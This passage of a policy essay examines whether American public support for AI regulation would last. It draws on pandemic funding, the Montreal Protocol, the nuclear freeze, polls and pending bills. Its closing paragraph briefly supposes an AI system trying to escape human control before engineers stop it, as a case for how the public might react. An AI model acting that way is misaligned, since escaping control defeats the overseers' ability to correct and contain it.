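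Relief was much easier to fund. Congress approved three rounds of payments to households in 2020 and 2021, worth up to $3,200 per adult, and President Trump's name appeared on the paper cheques in the first round. Politicians competed for credit for money that people could see, which fits the pattern Healy and Malhotra found in counties.

A collapse in public support can't explain the failure. Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey with 2,104 adults in the autumn of 2023. Since 2021, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for relief by 3 points, but people still clearly preferred prevention. In the 2021 survey, even most Trump voters said that the federal government had spent too little on pandemic preparation before Covid.

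Downs's cycle explains the loss of urgency better than it explains these opinions, and Patashnik's account fits the outcome in Congress. Future victims of a pandemic can't organise, because nobody knows who they will be. People who had already suffered had stronger reasons to ask for compensation or treatment than for prevention. Lockdowns and school closures, rather than the virus, had hurt many others, and that experience made them suspicious of public health agencies. Widespread personal harm from AI could likewise lead people to demand compensation or oppose AI rules, rather than demand safety testing.

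### The ozone layer

Governments have kept up protection of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, for nearly forty years. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Progress then slowed until 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0, and Reagan, who had opposed the nuclear freeze, ratified it. Later amendments ended CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

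Thinner ozone means more skin cancer, so people could fear for themselves as well as for the planet. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. In May 1987, newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favoured hats, sunglasses and sunscreen over a treaty, an idea that met with ridicule. In Sjöberg's terms, the idea treated a technological hazard as a lifestyle hazard.

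Personal fear probably helped to produce the CFC treaty, but other features explain its survival at least as well. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which gave it a strong reason to want its competitors held to the same rule. A fund set up in 1990 paid poorer countries to switch, so they gained from the treaty too. Patashnik considers these kinds of investments and beneficiaries necessary for a policy to last.

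The institutions then worked with little public attention. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities took action. In 2022, the US Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment phasing down a related group of chemicals, with support from 21 Republicans and much of the industry.

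Consumers barely noticed when their refrigerators used a different gas, but a company can't replace its most capable AI system with a safe equivalent that does the same work. Sjöberg found that people's attitudes to a technology depended partly on whether they thought something else could replace it. Support for limits on AI may therefore depend on whether people believe the dangerous applications can be forbidden without losing the useful ones.

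### What Americans would give up for AI safety

Survey questions already include one drawback of AI rules, slower development, and support remains strong, as Quinnipiac's September survey showed. This drawback is mild, though, because most Americans think AI is developing too fast and so see a slower pace as a benefit.

Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback. In the same survey, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 50% agreed with both (81 + 69 − 100). Nobody asked them to choose between the two. The share of Americans who would still put safety first could be as low as 12–31% if everyone who agreed with both chose staying ahead, or remain at 81% if they all chose safety. The poll therefore can't show whether support would survive a campaign built around China.

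The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that how long support lasts depends on whether the rules would also bind the rival country. Opponents of the freeze emphasised Soviet cheating, and opponents of AI limits can do the same with Chinese laboratories. Wlezien found that when Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union grew, they wanted more defence spending and somewhat less social spending. If they come to see China as a greater threat, they might similarly want more military AI and fewer limits on it, even if they remain worried about catastrophe.

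People would feel higher prices directly, but none of the questions above asked respondents to accept a more expensive service, a higher tax or a lost feature. Gilens and colleagues found that most people still preferred prevention when questions mentioned taxes and cuts to other programmes, but those questions didn't name an amount. A better survey would vary the amount at random, for example by asking some people whether they would support mandatory testing if it added $2 a month to the price of AI services and asking others about $20. If support fell sharply at the higher price, public backing for testing would depend on companies absorbing the cost.

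Electricity prices could also increase support for restrictions, because Americans who blame data centres for their bills may expect limits on AI to save them money, at least until developers pay for their own power.

### Bills for the Congress of 2027

The Democrats' victories in the midterms have improved the prospects of AI legislation. The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and unless it passes before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

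Public support for such a strict law is uncertain. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, a majority preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but respondents heavily favored mandatory standards over a ban. The obvious strategy for opponents of a ban is therefore to offer standards instead. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

Two other narrow proposals have sponsors from both parties. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Two months later, Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI. The testing bill addresses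 catastrophic risk directly, while the layoffs bill would put the personal harms of AI in the news through regular reports.

Hashim judges strong AI legislation much more likely since the midterms, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats would therefore have to compromise or find many Republican allies. That makes a strict law harder to pass quickly, but it could help a law last, given the research on one-party laws that Patashnik cites. A stricter law passed later with Democratic votes alone would be at risk of repeal when Republicans return to power.

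In Annenberg's survey, majorities of both parties' voters said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so they differ more in degree than in direction. One survey can't show whether the gap between them is widening. Party leaders may be a greater danger to bipartisan support, since voters who agree on guardrails divide over specific measures. If Trump vetoed a testing bill and Democrats campaigned on the veto, Republicans who now favour testing could come to see it as the other party's cause. The midterms didn't force those Republicans to choose between their party and testing, because candidates of both parties criticised AI.

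### Two forecasts for the AI mandate

One position is that public support for AI regulation is stable when it is based on judgments about society. This support includes most voters of both parties, and people who want AI kept under control for the country's sake have no reason to change their minds when they find a new job or their bills go down. The freeze polls, the small decline in support for disaster prevention after Covid and three years of level concern about AI all favour this view.

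The opposing view is that such a mandate is shallow. People support it when a pollster raises the subject, but few think of AI when they vote, and they haven't yet had to give up anything significant for it. Visible personal harm would give them a stronger reason to act, but it would also change their demands, leading politicians to focus more on jobs and electricity bills and less on testing systems for rare dangers. The failure of the freeze in Congress, the fate of pandemic funding and the local campaigns against data centres support this view. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise expect preferences to shift as people gain experience of AI.

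The two positions predict different things:

| Event | If the mandate is stable | If the mandate is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet year, with no major AI accident or new law | Demand for regulation stays near its present level, and support for particular rules survives questions that name a cost | General approval may hold, but fewer people call AI a factor in their vote, support falls once a cost is named, and Congress turns to other issues |
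| A recession | Support for safety rules holds, among people who lose work and people who don't | People who blame AI want job protection, people who hope AI will revive growth want looser rules, and catastrophic risk gets less attention |
| A serious AI incident | Support rises across the country, including among people far from the harm, and stays above its earlier level | Support and attention jump, then fade within months, and politicians compensate the victims and fix the particular fault |

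A quiet year would be the least informative of the three if pollsters asked only whether the government should do more, because both views allow general approval to stay high. Questions about costs and votes would distinguish the two views. If Congress passed a prominent law during the year, pollsters would also have to ask whether people supported that law, because Wlezien's model predicts that demand for further rules would fall even among satisfied supporters.

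The effect of a recession on support for AI regulation would depend largely on what people thought had caused it. Wlezien found that pessimism about the economy reduced support for social spending, and that part of the effect disappeared the following year. Support for AI regulation might not fall in the same way, because regulation costs the government little, but companies would argue that it eliminates jobs. Researchers could follow workers who were laid off and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. If the laid-off workers came to want more job protection but not more safety testing, that would be evidence that personal harm shifts public demand away from preventing catastrophes.

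The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the third prediction. Opinion on the pace of AI was about the same in September as in February, but most people in Engagious's August groups had not heard of the attack, so the result reflects low public awareness more than how people would react to an attack they knew about. The public would almost certainly hear about an incident that killed people.

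The kind of incident would also matter. If an AI system caused a long power cut in one region, most victims would want their power back and compensation, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that politicians would gain votes by providing them. People elsewhere might ask whether the same system could fail near them. If an AI system tried to escape human control and engineers stopped it in time, there would be no victims to compensate, and the public response would depend almost entirely on judgments about what could have happened to everyone.
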